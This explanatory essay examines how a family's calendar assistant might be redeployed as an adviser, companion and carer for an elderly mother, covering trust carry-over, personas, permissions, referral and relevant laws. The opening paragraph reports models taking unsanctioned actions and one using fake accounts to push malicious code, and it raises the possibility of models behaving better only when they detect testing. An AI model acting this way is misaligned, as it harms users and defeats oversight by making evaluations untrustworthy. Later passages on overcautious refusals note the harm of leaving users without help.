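Newer models can behave better or worse than older ones. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than the company's previous models had. Newer Claude models, however, behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested. This matters to a family because only better training would make the newer models safer at home.

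The old model's record is still some evidence about the new one if successive versions resemble each other. Suppose the old and new versions correlate at 0.7 on scheduling, and scheduling correlates with care at 0.65. If the old scheduling record is evidence about the new model's care only through the new model's scheduling, the correlation between the two is 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.46. The good year that would have raised the estimate for care from 60 to about 80 without the update now raises it to about 74. An update that retrained the model's manner or its limits could make the record of its conduct useless as evidence.

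Such updates are frequent. In Epoch's October results, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent. By mid-November, Epoch was testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 17 points apart. A family that has used one assistant for a year, with the same name and voice throughout, may have only a few months' experience with each of several models, and none with the model that will be sitting with the mother.

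## Ways to deploy one assistant in many roles

When a company offers its calendar assistant as a carer, it has to decide what to keep from the old role. The carer could keep the assistant's name, voice, access to the family's accounts and memory of the past year, or start without some of these. The company can also publish how well the assistant does the new job, and decide when it should stop and refer the family to a person.

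Manzini and colleagues set out an early standard for deployment decisions in 2024, when they thought that highly capable assistants acting across many areas of life did not yet exist. They ask that both the assistant and its developers be competent and aligned, and that users have evidence of this from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside bodies that set and enforce rules. What an assistant is supposed to do depends on its role, so a company that has met this standard for a scheduler has to meet it again for a carer.

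They also distinguish trust from confidence. A patient who knows nothing about a doctor's motives can still rely on licences, professional rules and the law, and so has less need to trust the doctor personally. A company could likewise give the family reasons to rely on its carer that do not depend on the calendar.

### One identity or several

A persona is the name, voice and manner that an assistant presents. One model can have several, so the family might talk to Ada about appointments and to Ben about the mother's care. The hope is that people will judge each persona on its own record, much as students in the smart home experiment did when each room had its own voice.

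People often prefer a single identity. In *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment*, Luria, Reig and colleagues (2019) had people act out scenes with agents that stayed in one robot body, moved between bodies, or shared a body with a second agent. *Robot Embodiment & Re-Embodiment*, by Zimmerman, Stienfeld and colleagues, reports that the study had 18 participants and that the scenes included having a driving-licence photo taken and returning to hospital for X-rays. Participants were comfortable with an agent that moved between bodies and found a service more seamless when it did. They had more doubts when the job required expertise.

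In a follow-up, *Not Some Random Agent*, Reig, Luria and colleagues (2020) took 48 people in pairs through a mock clinic, department store and hotel, with a different arrangement in each place. In one, the robot had a single agent that belonged to the business and served everybody. In another, the business gave each customer a personal agent. In the third, the robot was taken over by a "Life Agent" that helped the person with everything else, at home and elsewhere. Twenty-two people found the Life Agent most comfortable, 13 chose the single agent and five chose the personal agent from the business. One participant said that in an anxious moment it would be nice to have "old friendly Basil along who knows everything about you".

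Yet participants gave the Life Agent lower trust ratings than the single agent, and some feared that an assistant with many jobs would do none of them well. Nine people doubted its expertise in the clinic, compared with six in the store and two in the hotel. The difference in trust was probably small, since Reig and colleagues describe the questionnaire results as fairly uniform. Participants also had to imagine being familiar with a Life Agent, because none of them had lived with one. Still, the results suggest that the mother might feel most comfortable with the assistant from her kitchen while her son doubts that it knows anything about nursing.

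Choosing between several assistants can also be a nuisance. In *One Agent Too Many*, Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) gave 19 people two prototypes built on the same four voice assistants, which included Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant. With one prototype, users picked an assistant for each question. With the other, software sent the question to all four and read out the reply closest to it in meaning. People significantly preferred the second. The comparison put the first prototype at some disadvantage, because one of the four assistants was unfamiliar to every participant and another was unfamiliar to all but one. A family choosing between a scheduler and a carer would find the choice easier. Closeness in meaning is also a poor way to choose medical advice, since a reply saying two tablets are safe together may match the question as well as one saying they are dangerous together.

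*Meet My Sidekick!* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a robot separate personas leads people to blame only the persona responsible for a mistake. In the study, 36 people in three groups of 12 worked with a robot that made planned mistakes while handling blocks. One group met a single persona, Ping. Another met Ping and Pong, who shared control of the whole robot. In the third, Ping controlled the head and base, while Pong controlled the arm and gripper and spoke from a separate speaker on the wrist. When the robot fumbled one block and dropped another, eight people in the third group blamed Pong alone, while eight in the shared-control group blamed both personas. In another task, the robot swept everybody's blocks off the table, and the groups did not differ significantly in whom they blamed. The researchers suggest that people may have blamed both personas because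 this mistake involved the base as well as the gripper.

Assigning blame to Pong did not clearly protect trust in Ping. In their main analysis, the researchers found no evidence that the arrangement of personas affected how competent or trustworthy people thought either persona was. They then swapped the ratings of four people who seemed to have confused the names. With those ratings swapped, Pong's reliability rating fell from 4.53 to 3.10 out of seven after the mistakes, while Ping's showed no clear change. But this analysis combined everyone who had met two personas, so it does not show that dividing up the robot caused the difference.

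Moore and colleagues suggest giving error-prone jobs to a smaller, specialised persona, so that people keep trusting the system as a whole. This would suit a company better than a family. If Ada and Ben run on the same model, they may misread dates in the same way, but their separate names make the son more likely to blame only Ada for a mistake.

Personas can also make one opinion look like two. Suppose Ada and Ben each answer 10 per cent of questions about medicines wrongly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about the same question 1 per cent of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of *r*, then

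chance that both are wrong = 0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9

With a correlation of 0.8, which might occur if Ada and Ben share a model, the figure is 8.2 per cent. The son who asks Ben to check Ada's answer gains very little, though he may feel much more certain.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless favours showing users several personas at once. The paper argues that a single confident voice discourages people from questioning it. People who catch its errors in subjects they know may still trust it in subjects they cannot check, and competing answers would at least make them compare. But the paper wants the differences to be "substantive rather than theatrical", and it cites an experiment by Song and colleagues in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than one agent did. It also acknowledges that researchers know very little about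 how people use such systems over time.

Users may trust a persona with a profession before it has done anything to earn that trust. In *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025), users talked with several agents that had professional profiles. On the first of three questions about social presence and trust, they gave this system an average of 3.33 and a baseline system 1.42. One user said it was closer to consulting real experts. The systems also differed in other ways, but users mentioned the profiles as a reason for their ratings.

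A company could keep the advantages of separate personas by saying plainly that they share a model, and by warning users of every persona when a fault may affect more than one. Developers already treat personas as different presentations of one system. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets businesses give the model another name and personality. It compares Claude to an actor whose underlying values should stay the same whatever part it plays. If training achieved this, a family would have good reason to carry over trust in the model's integrity from Ada to Ben. The tests of models' conduct give reason to check whether training has achieved it.

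### Reliability figures for the task at hand

When the son asks about his mother's tablets, the screen could show that the assistant correctly answered 140 of 200 test questions on drug interactions. He could then judge the assistant on evidence about that task instead of guessing from how well it handles his calendar.

If a good calendar has led a user to expect 90 per cent accuracy, they may still expect too much after seeing a score of 70 per cent. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* revised their beliefs only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

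The closest experiments on whether reliability figures limit carry-over studied systems with several automated aids. Accurate information and feedback about each aid did not fully stop a bad one from affecting trust in the rest. Those aids had fixed jobs, and there is still no evidence that displaying reliability limits carry-over between an assistant's social roles. Researchers could test this by randomly varying how well an assistant keeps a calendar and showing only half the participants its score as an adviser.

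A single percentage can also mislead people about how well an AI performs a role such as care. A company might advertise a monitor as 95 per cent reliable because it raises the alarm on 95 per cent of days when the mother falls and on only 5 per cent of days when she does not. If she falls on one day in 100, then over 2,000 days the monitor will catch 19 of her 20 falls and raise 99 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six will be real. The son needs to know that he can be reassured when the monitor is silent, but that most alarms will be false. Otherwise he may stop answering them.

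Companies could report missed falls and false alarms separately, in numbers of days rather than percentages, and would have to measure both again after each update. A useful figure for companionship is much harder to think of, because a conversation that cheers the mother up for an hour might also make her less likely to ring a friend.

### Permissions that start afresh

A company can limit what the assistant does in a new role, no matter how much the family trusts it. As a carer, the assistant might at first be allowed only to observe and make suggestions. It could later be allowed to act with approval, and eventually alone, but only if its record as a carer justified each step. A year of handling appointments accurately would not entitle it to buy anything or change the mother's routine.

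Manzini and colleagues mention two such checks: regular time-outs, when an agent stops so the user can review and authorise what it is doing, and a ban on certain actions. Pochampally and colleagues propose setting permissions by type of action. The students they studied wanted to give approval before an email was sent far more than before any other task.

These controls limit reliance without changing trust. The son may be far too impressed by how the assistant handles the calendar, but it still cannot order a new prescription. The software that controls accounts and devices has to enforce these limits, because instructions to the model are not enough. Ghosh and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift from assigned instructions and personas within about eight turns of conversation. An afternoon with the mother would involve many more turns.

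The less often a role requires a decision, the longer the assistant should take to qualify for permissions in it. Suppose the company requires good evidence that the assistant makes mistakes less than 5 per cent of the time. Dividing three by the number of error-free trials gives a rough upper limit on the error rate, so the assistant would need 60 supervised decisions without an error. With two tablet reminders a day, that takes a month. But if the mother falls twice a year, the assistant would need 30 years to show that it responds properly to falls. The family cannot collect enough evidence about rare emergencies at home, so the company has to provide it from simulations and many other households.

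Constant requests for approval also have drawbacks. If two actions in 100 are wrong and the son notices half of those, he has to answer 100 requests to prevent one mistake. That is worthwhile for messages to his mother's doctor but not for routine calendar entries. He might also start approving requests without reading them. Pochampally and colleagues warn that when settings become too complicated, people may choose ones that are much too loose or much too strict.

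A more serious difficulty is that a carer can do harm by waiting. If the mother is on the floor and her son's phone is off, an assistant that needs his permission to call an ambulance is worse than a simple alarm. The family can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as ringing the son, then a neighbour, then the emergency services, without authorising the assistant to do anything else.

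### Referral and refusal

Even a good adviser should refer some questions to someone else. If the son asks whether two tablets are safe to take together, the assistant could explain what the leaflets say and put him in touch with a pharmacist.

An assistant can make the answers it gives more reliable by referring hard questions elsewhere. Suppose it would get 90 per cent of all questions about medicines right, but only 60 per cent of the hardest fifth. If it refers that fifth, it will answer 97.5 per cent of the others correctly. To gain this, it has to recognise which questions are hard. If it refers a fifth of all questions at random, it will still get 90 per cent of the rest right.

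Designers could also divide the work among roles. *Collective Voice* (2025), a study of a chatbot for people recovering from eating disorders, suggests that future research explore separating emotional support, information and professional oversight, perhaps with a clinician taking part. It also warns that dealing with several personas could burden people and make recovery harder, a risk that would also apply to a woman with a failing memory.

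Refusing is easy for a company but may leave the user with no help. Earp and colleagues used the example of the lonely user to show that the same refusal can be sensible from a maths tutor and wrong from a mental health screener. Telling the son to ask a pharmacist at two in the morning protects the company more than it helps his mother. In a useful referral, the assistant names someone who is available, passes on the medication list with permission, and says what to do in the meantime.

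Developers' documents set some minimum rules. Under Anthropic's constitution, a business can restrict Claude to a narrow role, but Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. It should also direct them to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above a business's instructions, and a business's instructions above the user's, so a business can narrow the role but cannot remove OpenAI's limits. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, so a family choosing a carer would also need to know how often the models behave that way.

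### Laws that follow the role

Some laws regulate what an AI system does for people, whichever model it uses. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. An assistant in Illinois may therefore book a therapy appointment but may not act as the therapist. It is harder to tell whether the law applies when the assistant serves as a companion and a user talks to it every evening about her grief.

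California passed two laws in October 2025 that took effect at the start of 2026. Senate Bill 243 covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide that includes referral to crisis services. The law exempts bots used only for certain purposes, such as customer service, so a general-purpose assistant might be covered even if the family first installed it as a calendar. Assembly Bill 489 prohibits AI developers and deployers from using titles or wording that falsely imply a health-care licence. A company that called its carer Dr Ben, rather than just Ben, would risk breaking this law.

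The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, attaches many of its duties to a system's intended purpose, which depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system intended to triage emergency patients counts as high-risk, whereas a calendar does not. Under separate rules, makers of general-purpose models must document them and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce serious risks. If another company gives a general-purpose system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, that company takes on the provider's duties.

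This structure works well when a business turns a scheduler into a medical product, but less well when a family does something similar by itself. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and the son can ask the calendar assistant to watch his mother even if no one advertised it for that. California's test for companion chatbots looks at what a system is capable of doing, so it may cover more of these cases, along with some systems that people never use for company. A provider that sees thousands of customers using its scheduler as a carer could also act before a law requires it to, by testing the system in that role or blocking that use until it has tested it.

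### Setting up the household's assistant

The family could keep one familiar voice for every role and still have different rules for each. The table gives one possible arrangement.

| Role | Does alone | Asks first | Passes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Adds and moves appointments | Sends emails or pays deposits | Whether a hospital visit can wait |
| Adviser on medicines | Explains leaflets and warns of possible dangers | Shares the medication list | Whether a combination is safe or a dose should change |
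| Companion | Talks, plays music and suggests ringing a friend | Tells the son about a private conversation | Talk of suicide or self-harm |
| Carer | Gives reminders and follows the agreed emergency steps | Changes the daily routine | Any decision to restrain the mother or change her treatment |

As long as the mother can decide for herself, the assistant should ask her, rather than the son, whether it may repeat what she told it in confidence.

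If the assistant started each role with no information from the others, it would lose useful facts, such as the mother's cancelled physiotherapy appointments. The company can let the assistant carry facts between roles while keeping each role's permissions separate. Some people will want to limit which facts it carries, too. Many participants in the study by Reig and colleagues wanted a switch to stop an agent from bringing matters from one setting into another, and one said that "work should be work and home should be home".

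Separation could also lead the family to trust the assistant too little on tasks it does well. Suppose they would notice 40 of every 100 dangerous combinations of medicines by themselves, and 90 with the assistant's help. If a rule kept it from discussing medicines, they would miss another 50. This is why the table treats warnings and reassurances differently. A wrong warning about two tablets leads the son to make an unnecessary call to the pharmacist, while a wrong reassurance leads his mother to take a dangerous combination.
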